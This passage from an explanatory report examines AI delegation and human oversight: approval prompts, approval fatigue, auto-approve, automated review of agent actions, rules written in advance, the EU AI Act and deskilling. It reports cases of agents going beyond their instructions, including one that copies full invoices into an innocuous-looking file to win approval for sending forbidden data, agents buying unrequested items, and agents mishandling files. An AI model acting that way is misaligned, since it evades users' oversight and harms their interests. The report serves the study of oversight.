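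An average close to zero would not by itself cover the officers' salaries, but the lender had brought them back to make more loans, a benefit that profit per loan doesn't capture. The lender also improved matters partly by changing how it judged its staff. When it began to count defaults explicitly in July 2024, officers made better use of what they learned from borrowers, and most of the problems with personal ties and targets shrank, although overload did more damage than before.

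Other studies also suggest that how a firm organises overrides matters. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question the AI's recommendations. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges, reports that some judges outperform the algorithm that advises them, though this finding comes from a sample of only 62 judges. Khoei's *When Models Fail* (2026) proposes that human underwriters protect lenders when conditions change in ways the model's training data doesn't cover. A firm that measured its underwriters in an ordinary year would miss most of that benefit, just as the pump maker would miss most of the benefit of checking for the wrong seal.

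In customer service, how much workers helped an AI agent depended on when they stepped in. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, ran a randomised experiment at Alibaba in August 2024 with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. An agent handled standard requests, under 10% of the total, while a worker supervised it. Chats got shorter, but customers gave much lower ratings to those eligible for the agent. When the software called in a worker because the agent couldn't solve the problem, service quality was maintained. When it called one in because the customer was already frustrated, workers wrote fewer messages, offered fewer solutions and were less successful at putting the chat right.

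Alibaba paid workers a quality bonus for chats they handled themselves but, according to Wang and colleagues, paid only by volume for the AI agent's chats they supervised. This may have given workers less reason to step in when a chat went badly, but it doesn't explain why they tried harder with technical problems than with angry customers. The agent also let workers concentrate on other chats, so overall service became faster with no clear change in quality.

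Alibaba gave the agent to all its service workers the day after the experiment ended. A firm can reasonably accept lower ratings on a tenth of its chats in return for faster service on all of them. But one day left little time to analyse the results, so the company had probably already decided on the next step.

Customers may value a person's involvement even when it doesn't improve quality. In Yang and colleagues' experiment at a large German savings bank, bankers who had the final say over an AI's investment advice changed the kind of advice given but not its average quality. Customers followed the advice more closely when they knew a banker had been involved, and earned more as a result. They seem to have done so out of emotional trust rather than a belief that the banker had improved the advice. A bank may therefore profit from keeping a banker in the process whether or not the banker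 has any real authority.

### Competitive pressure

A firm may also take a step because its rivals have, even if it would have preferred that none of them did. This motive is separate from the savings on checking, as an example with invented profits shows. Two pump makers each earn 100 while both check their orders. If one stops checking, it can cut its prices and win customers, so it earns 110 and the other earns 80. If both stop, competition forces them to pass the savings on to customers, but each still bears the cost of its extra mistakes, so both earn 90.

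Each firm earns more by dropping its checks, whatever the other does, so both drop them and earn 90 instead of 100. Either firm would have earned only 80 if it had kept its checks while the other firm dropped them. An agreement to keep the checks would help both firms, as would a rule requiring checks at every firm, although customers would lose the lower prices.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) describes a different way competition can go wrong. Each firm saves wages by automating, but the workers it lays off buy less from all firms. Because each firm bears only a small part of that lost demand, firms automate more than is good even for their owners. In this model, only a tax on automation solves the problem; retraining and income support do not. The model has one sector, one period and identical firms, so it is little help in predicting how quickly this would happen or whether new industries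 would replace the lost demand. In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had not changed their firm's employment, so layoffs were not yet large enough for the lost demand to matter much.

Competition can also slow delegation. The pump maker that keeps its checks can advertise fewer faulty deliveries, which changes the profits in the example if customers can see the difference. The German bank customers responded well to a banker's involvement, so another bank could win business by offering it. Competing on quality works less well when customers can't judge it until long after they have paid, as with a seal that fails in its third year. Competitive pressure towards unchecked delegation should therefore be strongest where mistakes take longest to appear.

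### Liability, unreliable output and bottlenecks

Liability increases the loss a firm counts in the checking formula. If the pump maker had to compensate its customers for their €150 share, a check at a 5% error rate would again be worth €5 to the firm, so it would pay the €3 to check. Catalini and colleagues recommend rules of this kind so that careless firms can't undercut careful ones. They also expect insurers to sell cover for what AI agents do. A firm like the pump maker sees a €300,000 error once a decade, but an insurer with 1,000 such customers would see about 100 a year and could charge more to firms that had stopped checking.

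But liability has limits. A firm with €100,000 in assets can't pay for a €300,000 accident, so without compulsory insurance it will still check too little. The people harmed must also show what caused the harm. Rejected borrowers in Germany found this difficult until the courts began to presume that a credit score had led to the refusal.

Unreliable output holds delegation back more directly. If its errors are independent, an AI that gets each step right 95% of the time completes five steps without error 77% of the time, and ten steps 60% of the time. Alibaba limited its agent to a small class of standard chats for much the same reason. This obstacle shrinks as models improve, but a firm's limited assets do not grow to match the harm its agents could do.

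Speeding up one part of the work may also just move the delay elsewhere. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to a human or AI interviewer, and human recruiters made every hiring decision. Recruiters at the firm had predicted that the AI would do worse, but the people it interviewed were 12% more likely to receive an offer, and those hired were no less productive. But recruiters needed about twice as long to review the AI's interviews as human-led ones, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*. An earlier version of the paper (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) also reports that recruiters gave the AI's interviews less weight and relied more on a language test.

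The recruiters still decided whom to hire, but their reviewing time became a more obvious place to save money. The firm might next have an AI summarise the interviews, which would give the software more influence over that decision.

The order of the steps in a job can also make AI not worth using. In another example from Demirer and colleagues, AI does two steps fairly well, with a 70% success rate, and two badly. If the two steps it does well are next to each other, the firm can hand both to AI and check the work once, which cuts the job from 28 units of time to 24.2. If a step that AI does badly separates them, each needs its own check, and the firm does best to use no AI.

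Once the success rate on the good steps passes 75%, each becomes worth handing over by itself. Such an office then gives half its steps to the AI at once, even if it had appeared to reject AI permanently. The firm would save almost no time at that point, so its managers could easily treat the change as too minor to discuss.

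## What human approval does once agents act

A firm that lets an agent act can still supervise it. At the pump maker's purchasing desk, the buyer could approve each action before the agent takes it, approve a plan for the whole purchase, watch the agent and interrupt it, or check the results afterwards. The table shows what she could catch with each method.

| Method | What the buyer can catch | What she will probably miss |
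|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A wrong quantity or an unfamiliar supplier on the order in front of her | A problem spread over several orders that each look normal |
| Approving a plan | A bad criterion, such as choosing on price when the factory needs seals this week | Any point where the agent departs from the plan |
| Watching and interrupting | An agent that keeps asking one supplier for the same bid | Anything that happens too fast to read, or while she is at lunch |
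| Checking afterwards | An invoice that doesn't match the bid, or one supplier winning nearly every order | A better supplier that the agent never asked |

Checking afterwards gives her the most to go on, but by then the order binds the firm.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers in the summer of 2025 about how they supervise agents that write software. Twelve worked at the same company as the researchers. The developers set limits beforehand, planned jobs with the agent and reviewed the finished code, but rarely watched it work. Most gave it small tasks that it finished quickly, which may have left little to watch. One developer tried to redirect an agent halfway through a task, but it didn't get back on track and the developer had to start again.

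A good plan can also make people feel they no longer need to watch the agent. In *The Work Behind Delegation* (2026), developers with well-structured plans stopped monitoring and waited, and one let agents run "for days without interruption". Several of Dhanorkar and colleagues' interviewees then judged the finished code partly by how good the plan had looked, which works only if the agent followed the plan. The buyer would make the same mistake if she approved a plan to ask six suppliers for bids and later took the order as proof that the agent had asked all six.

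Reviewing the results gets harder as agents produce more. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) cites a developer who said agents had increased a week's code from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that code they didn't write is harder to follow, and that they have to reread all of it after each correction in case the agent changed something else. Some treat passing the automatic tests as proof that the code is correct, but a buyer has no such test for a supplier.

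### Why people approve dangerous actions

When a person must approve each action, nothing happens without her consent, but the request she sees may not contain the information she needs. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some supplier invoices. The agent copies the full invoices into a file, then asks permission to send that file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks fine to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

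Eighty volunteers judged requests of this kind, half of them unsafe. People who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55% of the unsafe requests. Showing the exact details of the action cut this to 43%, and showing the user's original instructions plus a full log cut it to 33%. A display that arranged the same facts around the action's overall effect cut it to 24%, though the drop from 33% could be due to chance. When the problem depended on a chain of several steps, people did no better with this display than with the plain log. All these figures are rough because each display was tested on 20 unpaid volunteers.

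Decisions also took longer with the better display, with a median of 33 seconds compared with 16 for the ordinary prompt. At that rate, a buyer with 100 requests a day would spend about 55 minutes on them instead of 27. The firm has to decide whether the errors she catches are worth her time.

Many people read requests less carefully when they receive a stream of them, which researchers call approval fatigue. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, asked software practitioners how they handle permission requests. Just under half said they read them carefully, a third said they had become less careful over time, and a fifth said they approve by default. People probably overstate their care in surveys like this.

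*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents mishandling files and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the agent's actions went through on auto-approve, which some users had turned on to avoid answering hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files. Reports of failures can't show how often approval prevents one, but they suggest that both the number and the content of prompts matter.

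Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like the buyer's approval rate, that figure alone is weak evidence of how carefully people check. Anthropic therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one permission prompt per session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it only 13.6% of the time. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

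This is close to the check suggested earlier for the buyer, in which her firm inserts orders it knows she would reject. The testers weren't working on their own projects, though, and had little to lose from a mistake. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline either, since those who had got through 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers from the start. But even if people at work caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would still miss more than half.

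### Auto-approve and interruptions among experienced users

People who keep using an agent tend to stop approving its actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned on full auto-approve in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

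Anthropic thinks users change how they supervise Claude as they gain experience. Beginners check each action beforehand, so they rarely need to interrupt, whereas experienced users let Claude work and step in when something goes wrong. If so, experienced users' oversight may be better targeted than before, because they no longer spend attention on harmless commands.

The same figures could also mean that oversight is fading and that interruptions make up for only part of what people no longer check. The reasons Anthropic lists for interruptions give this reading some support. The most common, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 14% came when users had received enough help or wanted to take the next step themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented damage, but most of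 these interruptions look like ordinary attempts to get a job done.

Counting interruptions per turn can also mislead. If an experienced user's turns contain twice as many actions as a beginner's, 9% per turn is a lower rate per action than the beginner's 5%. A beginner who refuses a bad action when asked to approve it has also corrected Claude without interrupting it, so part of the rise may come from people making the same corrections in a different way.

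An experiment could distinguish between the two readings. Researchers would give both groups the same jobs with the same planted mistakes, and count how many each group stopped before they did damage. If experienced users' oversight is better targeted, they should interrupt mainly when there is a mistake. If their oversight is weakening, they should interrupt good and bad work about equally often. The researchers should also follow the same people over time, because those who reach 750 sessions may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

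The test with dangerous commands suggests that people who switch to auto-approve give up a check that was catching little. It covered only approval, so it can't show whether they catch more by interrupting the agent.

The February study also found less human involvement in harder tasks. On Anthropic's API, 87% of actions in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, showed some sign of human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex tasks, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has many, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users. Both percentages are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

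This isn't necessarily worrying, because harder tasks aren't always riskier. Deleting the wrong customer record takes one step but can do more harm than a compiler that fails a test, even though the compiler is harder to write.

In Claude Code, people interrupted Claude more often as tasks got harder. Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, usually to offer a choice between approaches. These questions give users a say in decisions they might otherwise have missed, but users who rely on them will hear only about the choices that the model treats as uncertain. For example, the purchasing agent won't ask the buyer about a substitute seal if it is confident that the seal will do.

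The study covers one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026. On the API, Anthropic could see only single actions, so it would have missed anyone reviewing the finished work elsewhere. Nearly half of those actions were in software engineering, where people can run the code to see whether it works. Experienced users may be slower to stop approving actions in jobs where checking the result takes as much expertise as producing it.

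### Automated review as the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making automated review, instead of permission prompts, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. An AI check lets most actions go ahead and blocks those it classes as risky. In October the company announced the same default for most Claude apps on these plans. The code editor Cursor has a similar mode, and its maker reports that only about 7% of chats in that mode interrupt the user even once.

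In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked most of the dangerous commands shown to the testers. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in agents that can work longer without stopping, ran the comparison itself. Still, it is plausible that the check outperformed the testers, because they stopped only one dangerous command in seven.

AI therefore now does some of the checking of AI that people used to do. This may well prevent accidents better, and people who approved nearly everything had little real authority over dangerous commands anyway. But Catalini and colleagues warn that the automated check could share the agent's blind spots.

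Permission prompts also let people refuse actions that were safe but unwanted. A check for dangerous actions isn't designed to stop an agent from ordering good seals from a supplier the buyer would not have chosen. The prompts had also told the buyer what the agent was doing, when she read them. With only the check, the pump maker could have fewer accidents while its buyer has less say over what the company buys.

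The vendor made this change. Users can switch back to approval prompts, and an administrator can choose another default for a whole team. But a small firm that does nothing now follows the vendor's judgement about which actions are too risky, without anyone there having discussed it.

Anthropic still recommends that people review Claude's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems. The question is how people can keep their say over important decisions without having to approve every command.

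### Rules written in advance

One answer is to have people write rules before the agent starts. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people from outside the software industry. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. The agent attempted 18 actions, and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

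One group decided on every action. Another decided only on the ten that an automated review sent them, which included all seven unwanted ones. A third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

The people who wrote rules blocked a smaller share of the unwanted actions than those who decided on every action, by about 20 percentage points. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision, and they usually said yes when the agent asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, people approved 133 when asked, and "allow" rules let through the other 15.

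It isn't clear why the people who wrote rules approved so much. Of the 35 in this group, 31 had chosen "ask" for spending, and 19 of those approved the lounge pass. That is 54% of the whole group, compared with 32% of those who decided on every action. Stricter people may have chosen "never" and so not seen the request, but that can't explain this gap, because the 54% counts them too. Perhaps the rule writers felt the rules were already protecting them. They reported feeling about as much in control as the other groups did.

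Yan's participants weren't spending real money. People who joined late all went into the rule-writing group, although the result held without them. Four broad categories may also have been too few for anyone to write firm rules confidently. For example, a person who wants the agent to book an airport ride can't sensibly forbid all spending.

The experiment is mainly evidence against "ask" rules. Every attempt to read private data in the simulated day was unwanted, so "never" would have blocked them all without blocking any wanted ones, but only 10 of the 35 chose it. The pump maker's €5,000 limit at least settles some decisions beforehand. But it has the weakness that Hossain and colleagues identified, since the agent could place three €4,000 orders with the same supplier in a week, each within the limit. A monthly cap on total spending per supplier would catch this without anyone having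 to read a prompt.

Experienced users write firm rules, but these are often very broad. By June 2026, about half of command-line users of Claude Code had written a rule letting some commands run without asking for approval. Anthropic found that many of these rules allowed practically any command, so they spared users the prompts but set almost no limit on the agent.

### Fewer but weightier approvals

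Another answer is to ask people for approval less often, and about things that matter more. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that people use their power to reject when they are asked about what they want done. But the gap doesn't measure how much more carefully they read plans, since a plan contains more to disagree with and sending one back is a normal way to improve it.

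*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, describes a system in which the user decides once on a whole plan instead of answering a prompt at each step. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan, then asks again after it has written the code. The buyer could approve how the agent will weigh price against delay, then check its purchases against that plan at the end of the month. This would give her back a choice that the ranking software took over at the third step.

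Some actions still deserve their own approval. Salerno and colleagues suggest that approval prompts show whether the user can undo an action, and that software require extra confirmation when undoing it would be difficult or impossible. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of actions on its API appear irreversible, so a person who now faces 1,000 requests might face about eight. For reversible actions, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

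But the actions must be sorted first, and the buyer won't see an order that the software wrongly labels as easy to undo. A yes-or-no label is also too crude for purchasing. She can cancel a seal order for €300, but getting out of a two-year supply contract might cost far more, so the firm should base the approval threshold on the cost of undoing the action.

Asking people for approval less often may not by itself make them more careful. In Yan's experiment, the automated review cut the number of requests from 18 to 10, yet people approved 46% of the unwanted actions, compared with 40% when they decided on everything, a difference that could be due to chance. The sessions lasted only about 11 minutes on average, probably too short for fatigue to set in, so the experiment couldn't show how much fewer requests would help over a full day.

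### The duty of human oversight in the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk AI but does not generally require a person to approve each action. *Article 14*, as published on the European Commission's website, requires developers to design these systems so that people can understand their limits, monitor them, override or reverse their output, and stop them. The people in charge must also be able to stay aware of automation bias. The article requires confirmation beforehand only for systems that identify people remotely by features such as their faces, where two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

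Firms that use high-risk AI have their own duties, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months and tell affected workers before using such a system in the workplace.

Neither article applies yet. The rules for high-risk AI start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*. For AI inside regulated products, they start on 2 August 2028, according to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*. The amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in the Official Journal of the European Union, explains that technical standards and national supervisory arrangements were running late.

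As of December 2026, the parts of the Act in force include its bans on certain practices, most of its transparency rules, and its duties for makers of general-purpose models. Firms that use AI also have an AI literacy duty, which is the closest of these rules to human oversight. Firms previously had to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but the July amendment softened this to taking measures to help staff develop that knowledge.

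Article 14 may never apply to the pump maker. The National Law Review lists employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure among the uses in Annex III, and buying seals for pumps doesn't obviously belong to any of them. Article 14 probably would apply to a firm that uses AI to rank job applicants.

For those firms, much will depend on how regulators interpret the requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system. Anthropic's testers could refuse any command but let 86% of the dangerous ones through. A regulator who asked only whether staff could stop the system would have found nothing wrong. Regulators would learn more if firms planted known errors and reported how many their overseers caught.

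In its February study, Anthropic advises lawmakers against requiring approval of every action, arguing that this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. Anthropic sells agents, so the advice serves its interests, but the test with dangerous commands supports the advice.

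## Whether delegation can be taken back

Under Article 14, people must be able to stop a high-risk AI system, but stopping the software doesn't restore the way a firm worked before. If the pump maker switched off its purchasing agent after three years, the buyer might no longer compare bids well, the factory might rely on daily orders, and the firm's purchasing rules and supplier records might exist only in the vendor's system. Lost skill, work reorganised around the AI and dependence on a supplier can each make a step in delegation harder to undo than to take. The gradual disempowerment hypothesis depends on at least one of these obstacles being strong, because people haven't lost much influence if they can easily take it back.

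### A model of skill and delegation

Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, work out what happens when a person's skill and her use of AI affect each other. Path dependence means that where a process ends depends on where it started or on its early steps. In their model, a person faces many similar tasks, such as choosing suppliers. Her skill *s* runs from 0, for someone with no practice, to 1, for perfect work. She gives a share *p* of the tasks to an AI with skill *a* and does the rest herself. Errors cost (1 − *s*)² on an average task of hers and (1 − *a*)² on one of the AI's. Two equations describe how her skill and her delegation change over time:

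rate of change of *s* = *s*(1 − *s*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *s*) − Δ·*p*·*s*]

rate of change of *p* = κ·*p*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *s*)² − (1 − *a*)²].

The first term in the first equation's square brackets is learning, which grows with the share of tasks she does herself and with how much she still has to learn. The second term is forgetting, which grows with the share she delegates and with how much skill she has to lose. Δ sets the strength of forgetting. In the second equation, she delegates more when her errors do more harm than the AI's, and less when they do less harm. κ sets how quickly she adjusts. The factors outside the brackets keep *s* and *p* between 0 and 1.

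Almost every starting point leads to one of two stable outcomes. Either she reaches full skill and delegates nothing, or she delegates everything and her skill falls to zero. A curve separates the starting points that lead to one outcome from those that lead to the other. On that boundary lies a saddle point, where she is exactly as good as the AI and her learning just offsets her forgetting:

*s* = *a* and *p* = (1 − *a*)/(1 − *a* + Δ*a*).

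With a decay strength of 2 and an AI skill of 0.5, the saddle point is at a human skill of 0.5 and a delegation of one third. Raising the AI skill to 0.8 moves it to a human skill of 0.8 and a delegation of about 0.11. A person at the saddle point could in theory stay there forever, but a slight push off the boundary sends her towards one of the two stable outcomes.

For example, a buyer with a skill of 0.6 who delegates a fifth of her orders does better work than an AI with a skill of 0.5, so she gives it fewer and fewer orders and ends up doing them all herself. If the AI's skill is 0.8, she gives it more and eventually delegates everything. She starts on the side of the boundary that leads to full delegation, even though her own skill rises at first because she still handles most orders. Her skill starts to fall once she delegates about a quarter of them.

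A person cuts back her delegation only while she outperforms the AI. Fewer people outperform a better AI, so improving the AI enlarges the region that leads to low skill. As the AI's skill approaches 1, the region that leads to high skill disappears.

The split depends on the feedback between the two equations. If the firm fixes the share of orders that the AI handles, the second equation no longer applies. The buyer's skill then settles at the same level wherever it started, because she learns faster than she forgets below that level and forgets faster than she learns above it. With a decay strength of 2 and a fifth of orders delegated, that level is 0.67, however good the AI is.

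Huang and Vishnoi did not calibrate the model to people, so these numbers illustrate a mechanism but can't predict anyone's skill. The two outcomes persisted when they changed the error formula, gave the person several skills, or let her learn by studying the AI's work, though they checked some of these versions only by simulation.

The model may make delegation look worse than it is, because it assumes that a person working without AI eventually reaches a perfect skill of 1 and so outperforms any AI below that level. If real buyers level off at 0.7, full delegation to an AI with a skill of 0.8 would permanently improve the firm's purchases, and the firm would lose only its ability to check the AI or do without it.

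The low-skill outcome is also reversible. The first equation implies that if the firm switched the AI off, the buyer's skill would grow back from any level above zero. Getting back to a skill of 0.8 would take her about 1.7 times as long from 0.1 as from 0.5. She stays at low skill because the AI does better work than she does every time she compares the two.

*The enrichment paradox* (2026) presents a rival model in which dependence on AI can become irreversible, and fits its forgetting rate to evidence from exams, colonoscopy, navigation and aviation. The fitted rates differ about 25-fold. These fits don't test the model, because a freely chosen forgetting rate can reproduce any single observed decline. The aviation figure is the share of pilots who failed certain tasks, not a decline. The spread does suggest that a forgetting rate measured in one job would be a poor guide to another.

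### Lost skills and skills never learned

If a buyer has lost the skill of comparing bids, the firm could ask them to start practising again. A recruit who has only ever approved an agent's orders never learned that skill and would need a teacher.

The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a study by Budzyń and colleagues (2025) of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced AI that points out suspicious growths, but the doctors still did some procedures without it. They found an adenoma in 28.4% of these unassisted procedures in the three months before the AI was introduced, and in 22.4% in the three months after.

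The study compared two periods and was not an experiment. The patients differed somewhat between the periods, and although Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for measured differences, they did not report how long doctors spent looking. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a real loss of skill is hard to reconcile with two other measures, adenomas per procedure and advanced growths, which did not decline significantly. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because adenomas per procedure still fell from 0.54 to 0.43, about the same proportion as the main measure. Doctors also found so few advanced growths, about 0.06 per procedure, that a similar decline would have been hard to detect.

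Later and larger studies are more reassuring. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura et al., 2025) followed a Japanese centre that installed AI in half its examination rooms. Over three years, detection did not decline in the rooms without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas kept improving. The study included 53 doctors (*Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al*, 2026). However, doctors could have improved for other reasons over three years, which could hide a small loss of skill.

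*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after they stopped using it. The table shows how often the doctors found a polyp at least 5 mm across.

| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
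| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's detection changed significantly. The plausible range for the experienced doctors excludes a fall as steep as the one in the Polish study, although the two studies measured slightly different things. But the AI hadn't helped these doctors find more polyps, so they may have relied on it too little for their detection to fall afterwards.

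Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish decline may fade once doctors stop using AI. The Polish doctors alternated between procedures with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it by the final phase. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Japanese centre also ran both kinds of procedure side by side and saw no decline. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss only in the Polish study. In medicine, at least, the case that experienced workers lose existing skills therefore rests on one disputed result.

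Researchers have better evidence that AI can stop people from learning. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an experiment from Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a library (a collection of ready-made code) that none of them had used before. Half could consult an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. This half scored 17% lower on a quiz taken afterwards without AI, and they had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Programmers without the assistant had run into more errors, and they probably learned from having to fix them. This matters for delegation because a person supervising an AI has to find its errors.

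The four programmers who only had the assistant write the code averaged 39% on the quiz. Two others had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own approach, so the more curious ones may have learned more anyway. The experiment also can't show a loss of skill, since nobody knew the library to begin with.

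*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) includes an experiment on fractions, a skill most adults already have. About half of the 585 participants worked through 11 problems with an AI that knew the answers, and the rest worked without it. Everyone then tried three more alone. The AI group got 71% right, compared with 77% for the others. The difference came mainly from people who had asked the AI for answers, who got 65% right. Those who had asked only for hints or explanations got 76%, although the two groups had started out about equally good at fractions.

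People are unlikely to forget fractions in fifteen minutes, so the gap more likely reflects missed practice or reduced effort, especially since pay didn't depend on correct answers. Liu, Christian and colleagues favour reduced effort, because people who had relied on the AI for answers also skipped more problems.

Neither experiment shows what years of use would do. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) cites an OECD review in which several studies found that people did better with generative AI but had no advantage, and sometimes did worse, once they lost access to it. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), the datasets with millions of observations of AI use don't measure learning, and the experiments that do have at most about a thousand participants.

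If failure to learn is the bigger problem, a firm may not notice it for a long time. The pump maker could go back to manual purchasing next month because its buyer learned the job before the company started using the agent, but going back would become difficult once she retired.

### Work reorganised around the AI

Even a buyer who has kept all her skill might be unable to take the work back. Suppose the agent orders seals every working day, in lots too small for her to have bothered with, and the firm turns its half-empty storeroom into a workshop. To return to manual purchasing, she would have to place about twenty orders a month instead of one, or the firm would have to find another storeroom. Both changes saved money and neither was a mistake, but together they made the agent hard to remove.

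Refusing to work without AI is one sign of such dependence. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, began a second study of programmers' productivity in August 2025, after its first had found that AI made experienced developers about 20% slower. This time, many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Their refusals made the new results unreliable, since those who expected to gain most from AI were probably the most likely to decline. The refusals show that developers disliked the idea of giving up AI, but don't establish that they were unable to work without it.

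Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in April 2023, and many developers lost access overnight. *Beyond Code* (2025) reports that Kreitmeir and Raschky found no significant overall effect on the quantity or quality of Italian developers' output, although the developers closed fewer issues (reported problems or requests). *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports that less experienced developers produced more and better work during the ban. ChatGPT was less than six months old at the time and could only answer questions. The ban is therefore good evidence that people can easily give up an assistive tool in its first months, but weak evidence about whether a firm could take purchasing back from an agent that has run it for years.

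In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers kept diaries during four days without language models. The study found that this left gaps in their working practices and changed how they saw the tools. People can put off a difficult report for four days, so a longer withdrawal would probably reveal more.

### Dependence on a supplier

A firm may be content with its agent but still unable to leave the company that sells it. Replacing the language model can be fairly simple, but replacing the system around it is harder because the firm has to connect the new software to its stock records, rewrite its purchasing rules and test the result.

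Suppose switching vendors would cost the pump maker €12,000, and the firm plans three years ahead. Its vendor can then charge up to €4,000 a year more than an equally good rival before switching would save the firm money. A buyer who can still do the job herself also limits the price, because the firm could go back to her. Once she can't, only the rival's price and the cost of switching limit what the vendor can charge. Losing her skill therefore strengthens the vendor's position even if the firm never intends to return to manual work.

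The vendor can also change the product, as Anthropic did with the approval default in Claude Code. Users could undo that change, but if a vendor retired a model or changed how it ranks suppliers, the pump maker would have to accept the change or pay to leave.

Customers of an AI vendor can also depend on the vendor's suppliers, which they never chose. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, disrupted ChatGPT and other services worldwide. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* recounts how news reports at the time described office workers' heavy reliance on language models. A firm could have compared AI vendors carefully without learning that a fault at Cloudflare could stop its purchasing.

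### Firms that took authority back

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, changed course after pausing hiring for more than a year while it developed AI, including for customer service. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said the company had given too much weight to cost in organising this work, and that the result was "lower quality" (Fortune, 2025). Klarna said it would invest in human support and promised that customers could always reach a person.

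Klarna only partly reversed course. A spokesperson told Fortune that the company remained "AI-first" and would still not replace employees who left, apart from hiring freelance customer-service agents. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* describes a trial of remote workers, who Siemiatkowski hoped would eventually replace the few thousand human agents Klarna used through outside contractors. Much of the plan was therefore to replace one group of human agents with another, rather than to move work from AI to people.

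Those few thousand agents probably made the change much easier. Klarna had always kept some people serving customers, so it still had working procedures and staff who could train newcomers. Customer-service workers are also easier to find than, say, experienced pump engineers, and bad service shows quickly because customers complain.

Zhou's endoscopy unit gave up its AI with even less trouble. In a three-month trial of a polyp-detection system, doctors found adenomas in 40.1% of procedures with the system and 41.8% without it. The difference could easily be due to chance, but the AI had shown no benefit, so the unit stopped using it. The trial had a set end date and compared the AI with unassisted work, and three months gave the doctors little time to lose any skill. The Chinese lender had left all its loan decisions to AI for about two years and was still able to bring back its loan officers.

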